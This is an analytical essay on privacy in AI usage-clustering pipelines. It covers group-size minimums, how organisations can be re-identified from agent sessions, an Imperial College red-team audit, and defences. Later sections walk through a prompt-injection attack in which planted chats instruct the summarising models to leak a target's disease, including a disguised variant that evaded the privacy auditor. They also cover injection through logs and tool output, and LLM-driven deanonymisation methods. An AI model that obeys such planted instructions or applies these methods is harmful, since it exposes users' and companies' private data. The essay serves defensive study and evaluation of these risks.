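sdcTools recommends the $p\%$ rule because a test of the largest contributor alone misses cases where two companies share nearly everything. With contributions of 50,000 and 49,000 out of 100,000, the (1,90) rule finds no problem, yet the second company can estimate the first's figure to within 2%.

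For usage clusters, though, the description often reveals more than the number of sessions. If a model names a cluster from 50 randomly chosen summaries, about 42 would come from the dominant organisation in the example above, and the model would probably describe that organisation's work. One solution is to withhold clusters in which a single organisation accounts for a large share of the sessions. Another is to draw the summaries evenly across organisations, so that the description reflects what they have in common.

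British guidance advises keeping the settings of these rules secret, because anyone who knows them can estimate a hidden value more closely. Anthropic's threat model instead assumes that an attacker knows how the method works and how each study was set up. This is more cautious, but it requires minimums that protect people and companies even when everybody knows them.

### Deciding who is one organisation

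All of these rules depend on knowing which accounts belong together. British statisticians have a register of businesses that pay value added tax or run a payroll, and it includes details of common ownership. They don't track looser links such as franchises, and they accept the remaining risk. An AI provider has only billing details, email addresses and traffic.

Resellers can make many organisations look like one. If a software company sells an agent to 500 law firms and runs it all through one API account, the pipeline counts one customer and withholds the cluster for falling below the customer minimum, even though the cluster might have identified nobody. This loses information but doesn't expose anyone. Unauthorised reselling is harder to interpret, because the number of accounts in such a scheme is a poor guide to how many organisations are behind them. Tamkin and colleagues found several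 accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

Personal accounts used at work cause the more dangerous mistake, because they make one organisation look like many. Anthropic's 2026 pilot left out business customers, but that doesn't exclude employees who pay for personal plans. An account minimum can't establish that users are unrelated, so 45 colleagues on personal plans meet it just as 45 strangers would. This weakens Anthropic's reason for considering it very unlikely that a company's internal tool could show up in these clusters, which is that many unrelated users would have to be using it.

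Automated accounts similarly inflate the count. Tamkin and colleagues describe a coordinated network of accounts that used the same complex prompt structure to obtain sexually explicit role-play. One operator with 100 accounts would meet a minimum of 100 accounts, and an outsider could create accounts to pad a cluster with planted records.

Merging accounts with similar text would catch some of these networks, but it would also treat thousands of strangers as one organisation when they use the same harness. For example, everyone who uses OpenClaw with its standard instructions sends much of the same text. A private name such as `ledgerbridge` is much better evidence of a common employer. Since redaction should remove that name, the pipeline would have to group the accounts before redaction and pass on only a random organisation number. The provider would then be inferring where its users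 work, which is intrusive even if it deletes the evidence afterwards.

Many accounts will offer no evidence of which organisation, if any, they belong to. Treating them all as one organisation is safest, but it would withhold nearly every cluster in a consumer study. Treating each as a separate organisation adds no protection beyond the account minimum. A much higher account minimum is a reasonable compromise, because few companies have a thousand employees doing the same narrow task from personal accounts.

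### Working out what was withheld

Withholding a small group doesn't hide its size if readers know the total. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. An example from sdcTools applies the same subtraction to business statistics. A sector produced goods worth 56,600 million euros, and two of its three parts produced 47,600 million and 8,002 million, so the withheld part produced 998 million.

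Anthropic doesn't regard this as a privacy harm unless it leads to a further disclosure about a person, a small group or an organisation. That seems reasonable for frustration levels, but agent facets can be more sensitive. For example, a cluster might cover agents that maintain hospital booking systems, with "deleted live records" as the withheld category. Someone who had heard about such an accident at one hospital could infer that the hospital used this provider's agent.

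The standard remedy is to withhold a second category. If the release reports only that 70 conversations were low-frustration, readers know that medium and high add up to 30 but not how they divide. A table that crosses two facets may need up to three more cells withheld for each unsafe cell, because readers can subtract along both rows and columns. Even then, readers can narrow the range of a hidden value. In an example from sdcTools, four hidden values have row totals of 7 and 3 and column totals of 6 and 4, so the first value must be between 3 and 6.

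Rounding often loses less detail. Rounding the frustration counts to multiples of five gives 70, 30 and 0, and a published zero could stand for anything from 0 to 4. Whole percentages also hide single cases in large clusters, since one percentage point of 10,000 sessions is 100 sessions, but in a cluster of 100 they give the exact count. Another option is to add random noise to the counts.

Anthropic's published usage statistics have a category called "not_classified", which combines records removed for privacy with records the model could not classify. Anyone who subtracts the other categories from the total therefore gets only the combined figure. This hides the number of records removed for privacy well if many records are unclassifiable, but poorly if almost none are.

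Readers can also subtract one release from another. If a provider published the number of sessions involving payroll software, and later published the same figure without haulage firms, the difference would be the number of sessions from haulage firms. British guidance recommends always using the same categories for this reason. Anthropic considers the risk low across its studies because each draws its own random sample, and says it would reconsider if it ran several studies on the same sample.

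Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small. This avoids gaps altogether, but some released clusters then combine unrelated activities. Merging can defeat the minimum without anyone noticing. Suppose that clusters of 12 payroll repairs, 15 clinic bookings and 18 stock checks become one cluster of 45. If the new description lists all three activities, each phrase still describes a group of fewer than 20 sessions. The minimum works only if the description applies to every session in the cluster.

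### What a higher minimum costs

After outside auditors at Imperial College linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, Anthropic said it would raise its user minimums substantially. The effect of a higher minimum depends on the number of small clusters, and usage data usually has many. Suppose a run produces 1,000 clusters. The largest has 10,000 sessions, the second has half as many as the largest, the third has a third as many, and so on down to 10 sessions.

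| Minimum sessions | Clusters released | Share of sessions covered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | 88% |
| 100 | 100 | 69% |
| 500 | 20 | 48% |

Raising the minimum group size from 25 to 500 removes 95% of the released clusters, but the remaining ones still cover nearly half of the sessions. Coverage can therefore seem adequate even when most of the detail is gone. The Government Analysis Function suggests reconsidering any table that is more than 60% suppressed and using broader categories instead.

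Broader clusters keep more sessions but describe them less precisely. "Repair payroll exports that drop leading zeros" might become "Fix payroll software" and then "Maintain business systems", which is broad enough to also include a session that deleted payroll data. Using one minimum for every subject probably discards more sessions than necessary. Anthropic notes that narrowing a cluster to 20 real people matters much less if the subject is swimming than if it is ending a relationship. By the same reasoning, a provider could accept smaller groups for routine code formatting than for layoffs or security incidents.

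Minimums by organisation also remove tasks that only a few customers perform, and Anthropic acknowledges that such tasks did not appear in its February 2026 study. For example, the first hospitals to let an agent change prescriptions would be missing until enough others did the same, however many sessions they ran. Anthropic's safety staff don't face this limit, because their version of the pipeline doesn't apply the minimums.

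## Identifying organisations from code, file paths and workflows

A cluster can meet every minimum and contain no names, yet a reader may still be able to tell which company it describes. Finance researchers face the same problem when they hide a company's identity to test whether a model can predict share prices from old news rather than remember what happened next. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) removed names, dates and price movements from news about large American companies. They gave models 400 masked records, each with four possible companies of similar size from the same industry. The commercial models picked the right company in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for a guess based only on the amount of news coverage. Details such as a drug approval or the number of stores can be enough to identify a company.

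Those companies were famous, and the models' training data probably included text about them. A small haulage firm like Tarnbrook is much less likely to be identified that way, but its agent sessions record its internal workings in far more detail than any news report.

### Clues that redaction leaves behind

A released cluster might describe repairs to a haulage firm's in-house connector between its payroll and its bank, because the connector drops leading zeros from sort codes. The description names nobody, but the sort codes show that the firm is in Britain or Ireland, and probably few haulage firms there write their own payroll connectors.

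The table lists such clues, with invented examples. "Ordinary redaction" means scanners for credentials and recognisers for personal details.

| Clue | Example | Public material that could match it | Does ordinary redaction remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory and package names | `payrun/ledgerbridge/` | Code repositories, package registries | Usually not, apart from a person's name in the path |
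| Internal tool names | `ledgerbridge` | Job adverts, CVs, conference talks | Usually not |
| Unusual combinations of software | Lorry tracking, an in-house payroll and a cold-store controller | Job adverts, suppliers' case studies, public tenders | No |
| Deployment routines | Releases only on Sundays, after the last lorry is back | Engineering blogs, release notes, status pages | No |
| Error text | "Depot 14 ledger out of step" | Support forums, bug reports | Only strings such as email addresses inside it |
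| Ticket formats | `TBK-PAY-2207` | Commit messages in public repositories | Only if somebody writes a rule for the format |
| Order of steps | Union sign-off between the test and the release | Published procedures, audit reports | No, because there is no string to remove |

An internal tool name is the most dangerous of these because a single match may be enough to identify the organisation. If one former Tarnbrook developer has written "maintained ledgerbridge" on a public CV, a web search for "ledgerbridge" leads to Tarnbrook. The summarising model is told to leave out proper nouns, but it will only leave out the tool's name if it recognises it as a proper noun. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tested 12 models on more than 12,000 human names that could be mistaken for other kinds of word, and found that recall was 20–40% lower than for more recognisable names.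 Models may well miss internal tool names too, since developers often name tools after birds, planets and other ordinary things.

Error text is easy to match because developers paste it into public forums when they ask for help, sometimes from an account that shows where they work. Ticket prefixes often abbreviate the name of a company or project. The remaining clues are ordinary words, so a scanner leaves them in place.

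Matching business details to public records is already practical. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent with web access 40 of the search histories that AOL released in 2006 with users' names removed. They chose histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or interests. The agent proposed identities, and the researchers could confirm 10 of them. In some of these cases, a company's web domains, its licences or searches about its business matched entries in public registries. Because the researchers chose histories rich in clues, the one-in-four rate doesn't apply to ordinary users.

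Coding style is a weaker clue than directory and tool names, which an agent normally keeps when it edits an existing project. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) studies how well language models can attribute source code to the person who wrote it, and such methods could work on a raw agent log. However, a cluster description contains no code, and the model may have written most of the code in an agent session. Models can also rewrite a programmer's code, and *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (Pordanesh and Tan, 2026) tests whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do so well enough to mislead a program trained to recognise authors.

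### How three clues can leave ten firms

Each clue removes candidates. Suppose that 50,000 firms could be behind a cluster. One in 20 is a haulage firm, one in 10 keeps its payroll in its own database, and one in 25 releases software with a script it wrote itself. If these traits are independent, the first leaves 2,500 firms, the second leaves 250 and the third leaves ten:

$$50{,}000 \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{25} = 10$$

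Ten firms are few enough for a journalist to telephone. A fourth independent clue, held by one firm in ten, would leave about one.

The traits probably aren't independent, though. A firm that keeps its payroll in its own database needs developers, and developers write release scripts. The correct calculation uses the share of firms with each trait among those that already have the earlier ones:

$$N \times P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B)$$

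| How the traits are related | Firms left |
|---|---|
| All three are independent | 10 |
| One in five haulage firms with its own payroll database also has a release script | 50 |
| Every firm with a release script also has its own payroll database | 100 |
| Every firm with a release script is also a haulage firm with its own payroll database | 2,000 |

In the third row, the database clue adds nothing once the reader knows about the script. An attacker who multiplied the three shares would expect ten firms, a tenth of the true number. Correlation can also leave fewer firms than multiplying predicts. If only one in 250 haulage firms with its own payroll database had a release script, a single firm would remain. This is why an unusual combination of software is revealing even when every product in it is common.

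Gaps in public information also protect the company, because the attacker needs to find each trait in public sources. If 60% of the firms with a trait mention it publicly, and the mentions are independent, the right firm passes all three checks only 22% of the time ($0.6^3$). Otherwise, the attacker discards it and may settle on the wrong firm. Summarising many sessions in one description adds further protection, because the three clues may come from three different companies and describe a firm that doesn't exist. That protection disappears when one company supplies most of the cluster.

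Models are good at this kind of matching when they have a list of candidates. Ko and colleagues gave GPT-5 two of a person's film ratings, with inexact scores and dates, and asked it to find that person among 1,000 anonymous Netflix users. It succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for an older method built by hand for the task.

### What file names and anonymous interviews reveal

Anthropic's research shows that files can reveal a good deal about their owner. For its June 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic had a model use each session to assign the user to one of 23 broad occupational groups. The model could use the names and structure of files, the project context that the agent loads at the start, documents such as legal filings or clinical data, and the user's vocabulary. It wasn't allowed to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer whose script flags missing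 clauses in a folder of contracts belongs in the legal group. The model found enough evidence to assign an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

That figure is the share of sessions with an answer, whether or not the answer was correct. The model also read whole transcripts, which contain much more than a released description. Occupation alone would still leave about 2,200 of 50,000 candidates if they were split evenly among 23 groups. But folder names that suggest "lawyer" could also suggest a specialism, a country or a particular client.

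Researchers have tried to name individual participants in interviews in which Anthropic asked professionals about their work with AI. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step method. A model extracts identifying features from the text, a search over embeddings finds candidates with similar features, and a model compares the best candidates and rejects false matches. CyberScoop reports that the study identified nine of 125 people in the interview data, often from a summary of the profile alone. Attackers could apply the same steps to cluster descriptions, with companies as the candidates.

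Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, checked all 1,250 published interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They could not tell how many people they had missed, because the interviewees' identities have not been published, so they generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people whose identities they knew. On a test set of 143 interviews, they removed named entities with Presidio, Microsoft's redaction tool. This changed only 0.42% of the characters, and at least one of 12 attacking models or settings still identified 85.3% of the interviewees. The redacted text still contained ordinary phrasing, such as a description of someone's role together with a project and a time period.

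The 85.3% figure overstates the risk to an average person. The test set contained only interviews that at least one attacker had already solved, and everyone in it had a public web page. Each interview also contains about 800 words from one person, while a cluster description has two sentences about many sessions. The result applies more directly to the single-session summaries that the pipeline keeps internally. Still, it suggests that removing names gives little protection when a text is about one identifiable subject, and the description of a cluster dominated by one company is close to such a text.

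### How unique a workflow is

The order and timing of steps can identify a record even when each step is routine. Nuñez von Voigt, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues (2020) measured this risk in *Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining*, using 12 public logs of cases involving real people. Event logs resemble agent trajectories. The researchers assumed that an attacker knows a few randomly chosen steps of someone's case, and counted the case as unique if no other case in the log contained those steps. In 11 of the 12 logs, more than 62% of cases could be unique, depending on what the attacker knew.

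One log records how 1,049 patients with suspected sepsis moved through a Dutch hospital:

| What the attacker knows | Unique cases |
|---|---|
| Four activities with exact times | All |
| Four activities with dates only | 31% |
| Every activity with dates only | 70% |
| Activities, departments and age group, but no times | Up to about 37% |
| Activities and age group only | Up to 9% |

Exact times identify far more patients than the activities do, so a provider should leave the times out. In most of the logs, the activities alone made few cases unique. The two exceptions had many different activities and cases of very different lengths. Agent sessions, such as those in SyFI TraceLab, have both properties, so a released list of the programs in a session would probably be unique much more often than a patient's path through the hospital.

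An attacker can identify someone from a unique record only by connecting it to outside information. To measure the risk to a company, a study needs to look for distinctive patterns that recur across its sessions rather than for unique sessions, because a single odd session reveals little about its owner. A release routine that appears in thousands of Tarnbrook's sessions and nobody else's, for example, would act as a signature. Finding such patterns requires comparing variation within each organisation with variation between organisations, which the event-log study didn't do.

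Li, Funk and Saeed (2026) make a similar point about medicine in *Beyond Federated Learning*, though without measurements. They propose that hospitals share abstracted records of how their agents reach a diagnosis, and warn that the sequence of tool calls forms a "behavioral fingerprint". For example, a query to a rare-disease database reveals something about the patient even if the record contains no identifiers.

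Some evidence suggests that patterns of activity carry information even without text. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded encrypted traffic between users and agents, where they could see only the size and timing of the data. A classifier identified which of 50 agents someone was using with an F1 score of 0.866. The researchers then used the mix of agents each person used to guess which of 12 occupational groups the person belonged to. The right group was among their top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users and 69.1% of 49 real participants, compared with 25% by chance if the groups were equally common. A cluster release doesn't include network traffic, but detailed telemetry about step times and output sizes could expose similar patterns.

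### The Imperial College audit

The only outside test of released Anthropic Insights clusters appeared in August 2026. Before publishing the clusters from its pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic gave them to privacy red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab. The team had two weeks, a written threat model and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available if needed. They were asked to re-identify users or break the threat model in any other way. The clusters came from about 500,000 Claude.ai conversations and 250,000 Claude Code sessions, and Anthropic's staff had already reviewed each cluster by hand.

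The red-teamers didn't re-identify any user or find any violation of the threat model, but they linked one cluster, with high confidence, to the use of a popular open-source project. When many people use the same harness or code library, the cluster description can repeat phrases from the tool's text, or describe one of its functions specifically enough for a reader to identify the tool. Anthropic didn't count this as a violation, because the team could not connect the project to an identifiable person, small group or organisation. It left the cluster in the release.

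The threat model lists four harms:

| Harm | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|
| Identity linkage | Showing that a named person discussed their bankruptcy with Claude |
| Attribute disclosure | Inferring that a particular person has a serious illness |
| Small-group disclosure | Learning something sensitive about members of one recognisable congregation |
| Organisational disclosure | Finding a recognisable company's unannounced product plans |

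Anthropic includes the last of these, but as a matter of commercial confidentiality rather than personal privacy. It excludes facts about large anonymous groups, such as that some users are looking for a job, and findings that merely embarrass Anthropic. The published version also says that identifying a widely used tool isn't a harm in itself. Anthropic updated the document after the red-teamers received it, so they weren't working from exactly this text.

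The attacker in the threat model is a "motivated intruder", the UK data protection regulator's term for a competent person who wants to re-identify someone and will use any public resource to do it. Anthropic's version also has access to the most capable AI models. This attacker works only from published data, so the audit didn't cover planted sessions, which the Cliopatra study examines.

Anthropic also assesses each release against three criteria from the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation (EDPB, 2026). The board adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and opened it for public comment, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The first criterion, no record isolation, requires that no combination of details in the data be unique to one person. The law firm Freshfields cites the draft's example of an office where many people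 work in finance and many leave after 8 pm, but perhaps only one does both. The second, no linkage, requires that nobody can match the data to information about the same person elsewhere. The third, no inference, requires that the data not support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual.

The GDPR protects people, so all three criteria concern only them. A cluster could meet all three and still expose Tarnbrook's plan to close a depot. To cover organisations, a provider would have to apply the criteria again with "organisation" in place of "person". A cluster would then fail the first criterion whenever a combination of clues fitted only one firm.

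Anthropic limits the attacker's outside knowledge to what a member of the public could reasonably obtain. But the people most likely to recognise a company's internal tools are its former employees, suppliers and competitors, who know things that aren't on the web. A former Tarnbrook developer would recognise `ledgerbridge` immediately. Under the EDPB's "contextual" approach, anonymity is assessed separately for each relevant party, given what that party can do. Applying similar reasoning to companies would mean including these people in the test. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the draft also warns against relying on a party's lack of motivation to re-identify anyone, since motivation is hard to establish and can change.

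The audit is reasonable evidence that the released clusters don't expose individuals to a capable outsider with a modest budget. It barely tested the risk to companies, because the pilot left out business and API customers. Anthropic considers a private tool very unlikely to appear in the clusters partly because of that exclusion. If business data were included, a company with 5,000 developers could supply thousands of accounts that all use the same internal tool, and the mechanism the red-teamers found would apply to the tool's private name or functions.

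A failed attack also doesn't give an error rate. The red-teamers had no list of the people or companies in the data, so they couldn't calculate what share of them an attack would miss. Calculating that requires records whose owners the tester knows, as Wen and Li found with the real interviews.

Anthropic promised to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, so that only tools in extremely wide use would appear. It also promised to change how it generates descriptions so that they repeat less of the distinctive phrasing, to run the red-teamers' linking method on future releases, and to keep working with outside teams.

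### Comparing the defences

Replacing specific terms with general ones is the simplest defence. For example, `ledgerbridge` becomes "a bank connector" and "haulage" becomes "transport". If one firm in 20 is in haulage but one in five is in transport, the ten candidates in the example become 40.

Generalising also removes information that researchers need. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that announces thousands of layoffs. At a struggling retailer this suggests deeper trouble, while at a profitable technology firm it may be a sign of good management. With the company's name and the number of layoffs removed, the two announcements read the same. Similarly, an agent that "changed live records without asking" is much more worrying in a hospital than in a sports club, but researchers cannot tell which it was if the description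 leaves out the setting.

Text can be anonymised more thoroughly without losing more useful information. Wu and colleagues compared two methods on transcripts of companies' calls with investors. The first replaced names, dates and figures with placeholders, and GPT-4o-mini could still name 66.9% of the companies. In the second, a model masked the text, tested whether it could still identify the company or the date, paraphrased the text if so, and tested it again, for up to three rounds. That left 9.0% of companies identifiable. The researchers then had a model score each transcript to predict downgrades of the company's credit rating. A one-standard-deviation rise in the score went with a 6.1-percentage-point increase in the chance of a downgrade for the original text, 4.7 points for the first method and 4.9 for the second. However, GPT-4o-mini did both the rewriting and the testing, so a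 stronger attacker would probably identify more than 9% of the companies.

Wen and Li compared several treatments of their artificial interviews:

| Treatment | Characters changed | Average accuracy of the 12 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Remove named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Remove named entities, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Paraphrase passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 0.91% | 48.4% |
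| Delete those passages | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

The model that marks passages was built using records of what earlier attackers had searched for and found. This approach seems the most promising for clusters because it targets combinations of ordinary words that a list of forbidden terms can't cover. Anthropic could train a similar model on the Imperial team's linking method. Adding false details works about as well, but it would ruin a research data set, and some attackers dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors.

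A public vocabulary is stricter than generalising because it limits descriptions to terms that are on a public list or occur in the sessions of many unrelated organisations. This blocks `ledgerbridge` even if no model recognises it as a name. It doesn't block revealing combinations of permitted terms, since "haulage", "payroll" and "sort code" would all be on the list. It also wouldn't reliably have prevented the Imperial team's link, which could depend on how a description explained a tool's functions. Restricting descriptions to a fixed list of whole activities, such as "query a database", would protect organisations better, but it would miss the same things as fixed questions.

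According to Anthropic, larger minimums are the most effective remedy. They can limit how far a reader could narrow down the candidates in the haulage example. If at least 20 organisations in a cluster share every trait in its description, those traits can't narrow the candidates to fewer than 20. To ensure this, the pipeline would have to count organisations instead of accounts and leave out traits that only a few members have. A model that writes the description from a sample of summaries can't guarantee that it leaves them out, so a program or another model would have to check each trait against the whole cluster.

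The remaining defence is to attack each release before publishing it. A provider could ask some business customers for permission to include their sessions in a trial run, then give an attacking model the resulting descriptions and count how many of those customers it names. A simpler test would follow Dehkordi and colleagues and give the model four similar companies to choose from. These companies have to be well matched. When the finance researchers drew the alternatives at random, a guess based only on news coverage scored 36%, because the true company always had news and the others often didn't.

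A pass won't stay valid for long, because newer models are better at identifying people. On Wen and Li's unaltered test interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42.0% of people with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting. Anyone can download Anthropic's pilot clusters from a public website and try again with a later model.

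## Planted sessions and instructions hidden in tool output

An attacker with an account can act before a release by adding records to the data. Those records can contain instructions for the models that will summarise them. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes the first attack of this kind on a usage-clustering pipeline. The paper appeared in March 2026, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has accepted it.

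### How planted chats draw out a secret

The attacker knows a few details about the target, such as his age and one of his symptoms, and wants to learn his disease. The planted chats describe a similar patient so that k-means puts their summaries in the same cluster as the target's. They also instruct the model that names clusters to include any medical history found in the group. Because that model receives only summaries, the chats also instruct the model that writes the summaries to pass the text on unchanged. The planted chats mention no disease, so any disease in the published description should be the target's.

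An attacker can exploit the minimum group size, which is supposed to hide the target among other users. If the minimum is 50, the attacker plants 49 chats. The pipeline withholds them if they form a cluster alone, but releases the cluster if the target's chat joins them.

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of the pipeline, not Anthropic's live system. They wrote 100 synthetic medical chats as targets. In each run, they mixed one target with 1,000 real chats from WildChat and 49 planted ones. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time from the same facts without any cluster descriptions.

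| Result | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target joined the planted chats | 89% | 46% | 52% | 43% |
| Average success, searching the descriptions for keywords | 71% | 37% | 37% | 34% |
| Average success, with a model reading the descriptions | 81% | 44% | 42% | 39% |
| Abstaining version: targets answered for | 65% | 19% | 20% | 17% |
| Abstaining version: answers that were correct | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

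The average success rates include guesses. When the descriptions revealed nothing, the attacker fell back on the 22% method, so about half of the 34 successes against the Claude models came from guessing. The abstaining version answers only when it finds a matching description that contains a disease. All 17 of its answers were correct, which is more worrying than the average success rates because an attacker who gets an answer can trust it. With only 17 answers, though, the true precision could plausibly be as low as 84%.

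The paper's headline result, that the attack extracts medical histories from up to 65% of chats with nearly 100% precision, comes from Qwen models running prompts that Anthropic wrote for Claude. With Claude models, the attack extracts them from 17% of chats. The first summary protected many of these targets, because it kept the disease in only 49% of cases. If keeping the disease were independent of the target joining the planted chats, both would happen 21% of the time, close to the observed 17%.

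Larger samples make the attack much harder. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the abstaining version answered for 26 of 100 targets among 1,000 chats, 8 among 10,000 and 2 among 100,000. The researchers increased the number of clusters with the number of chats, so each cluster covered a narrower subject and the planted chats had to match the target more closely. Both answers at 100,000 chats were correct, although guesses based on five symptoms were already right 53.2% of the time. Two successes in 100 are consistent with a true rate from 0.2% to 7%. The 2% is the chance of success against one person for whom the attacker has planted chats, not the share of all users that a release would expose.

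Planting more chats doesn't necessarily help an attacker. At 100,000 chats, planting 1,000 instead of 49 raised the share of targets that joined them from 5% to 9%. But the naming model reads only 50 summaries per cluster, so with 1,000 planted chats it would read the target's summary only 5% of the time. This lowers the chance that the target joins the cluster and has its summary read from 5% to about 0.45%. Raising the minimum cluster size therefore seems to be a simple protection. If the minimum were 500 and the model still read 50 summaries, an attacker would need 499 planted chats, and the model would read the summary of a target that joined them only one time in ten.

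### Why the auditor missed the leaks

Annamalai and colleagues left the pipeline's final privacy audit out of these runs and tested it separately. They gave the auditor 163 cluster descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease. The auditor flagged none of them, whether it was a model from the same family or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 57.7% received the best possible privacy rating.

This is compatible with the 98% accuracy that Tamkin and colleagues measured, because their private examples contained inserted personal details such as names and addresses. In the attack, the auditor justified its high ratings by noting that the descriptions contained no names or locations and that the ages, genders and symptoms were common. That is a fair judgement of the text alone, but the descriptions are dangerous because the attacker already knows whom they describe. A better auditor with the same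 rubric would therefore probably make the same mistake.

A disguised version of the attack is meant to get past human reviewers too. It makes the cluster description look like an ordinary request on another subject, with the disease in a place the attacker knows to check. When the system used Claude models and the attacker knew five symptoms, the disguised version succeeded for 25 of 100 targets, compared with 26 for the undisguised one. Among successful clusters, the share whose descriptions mentioned the patient's age, gender or symptoms was 14.6% with the disguise and 100% without it. The paper doesn't report a test with human reviewers.

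### The coding test

The closest evidence for agents comes from a smaller test with API keys. In each of 100 target chats, the user asked for an app that displayed a company's name, and provided a random 24-character key for putting it online. The attacker knew the company and the type of app. With Claude models, the attack recovered the key from 56% of the chats. In the other 44%, the first summary omitted the key, so the attack succeeded whenever that summary included it.

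The 56% is hard to apply to real sessions because every target chat came from the same template, which included an instruction to make sure that the company name and key appeared exactly as written. That instruction was about the app, but the summarising model also read it and may have followed it. In an agent session, a key is more likely to be one line of a configuration file among tens of thousands of tokens, with no request to preserve it. The researchers report audit results only for the medical clusters. A description containing a company's name and its key should fail the audit, since the name alone scores 2 on the rubric.

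A pipeline with a credential scanner might do better, depending on the scanner. Entire's randomness rule would miss nearly all of these keys. A 24-character string exceeds the rule's 4.5-bit threshold only if it repeats at most one character, and repeats it only once. Fewer than one in 1,000 random strings of that length drawn from 36 letters and digits meet that condition.

### Is planting practical?

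Anthropic considers this attack possible but thinks the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the sampling window only after a study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a tight enough cluster, and pass automated and human review. During review, staff removed or redacted 1.8% to 3.3% of clusters in each of the three pilot studies, though not necessarily for privacy reasons.

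Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot weakens this argument because outside researchers now help design studies, so they or their acquaintances could know what to plant. Anyone can also read the published clusters. Annamalai and colleagues also cite evidence that malicious groups already send Claude enormous numbers of requests. The Imperial College audit can't settle the dispute because it didn't cover planting.

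Some arithmetic helps to separate the strong arguments from the weak ones. Suppose that a study samples one conversation in 1,200. To get about 70 planted chats into the sample, which would almost always meet a minimum of 50, an attacker would need to create

$$70 \times 1{,}200 = 84{,}000$$

chats. That is too many for most people with a grudge, but not for a large organisation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign, which the company attributes to Alibaba, to collect Claude's answers as training data. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic detected the campaign, and when it banned one group of accounts, the traffic moved to another. The comparison is imperfect because an exchange isn't a whole conversation, and some of the traffic may have been of a kind that the pilot excluded. Still, volume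 alone is not a reliable barrier.

Random sampling does more to protect the target than to stop the attacker. A target with one conversation has only a 1 in 1,200 chance of being in the sample, however many chats the attacker plants. Even at the 2% success rate from the 100,000-chat test, the attack's overall chance of success is about 1 in 60,000. Anthropic's conclusion therefore seems right for a private person who mentions a secret once.

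The same argument doesn't protect a company that uses agents heavily. If a secret appears in $n$ of its sessions and the study samples a share $s$ of all sessions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

With $s = 1/1{,}200$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this is over 99.9%. A project name or an internal plan could easily appear in that many sessions. The pilot excluded business customers, but a study of agents at work would need to include them.

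The sampling window protects against planted chats only while attackers don't know it. Anthropic tests each study on WildChat first, which could reveal a researcher's suspicious question but not a plan to plant chats in Claude's traffic. A simple remedy would be to sample only from a period that ended before anyone outside the company knew the question. Attackers could still plant chats continuously and guess that some researcher will ask what task the user wanted done, but that would take much more effort.

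### Writing into a session without an account

Outsiders can also put text into an agent's session without having an account with the provider, by writing a web page, code repository or email that the agent opens. For example, if employees can edit how their names appear in Tarnbrook's payroll system, any of the 212 people in the payroll session's query result could have put text into the log.

Shah (2026) points out in *LogJack* that software often records a user's input when it causes an error, so an ordinary user can write into logs that an agent later reads. When Shah told eight models to investigate and fix problems, they ran a planted command word for word in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). When told only to report findings, seven of the models ran it in under 2% of trials, but Llama still did in 30.0%. The lower rates are reassuring for a summarising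 model, which also only reports. But Shah measured whether models ran commands, and a model that runs none can still write a misleading summary.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured this more directly by having GPT-4o mini analyse synthetic security logs containing text from attackers. Without defences, the planted text succeeded in 38% of summaries on average, compared with 21% when the model only had to choose a label. The test used one small, older model, so the difference between the tasks is more informative than the rates themselves.

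Neither study clustered agent sessions, so the consequences for a usage pipeline are inferred. The most serious is that planted text could reach the pipeline through genuine accounts. Agents at thousands of unrelated companies might read the same software documentation. If text hidden there steered the summaries, the resulting cluster would meet any minimum number of accounts or organisations, and the attacker wouldn't need to create accounts or know the sampling window.

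In the coding test, the attacker couldn't change the target's own chat, so the attack failed whenever the first summary omitted the key. Tool output could also remove this main obstacle, because someone who can email a company's agent may be able to influence the summary of that company's session.

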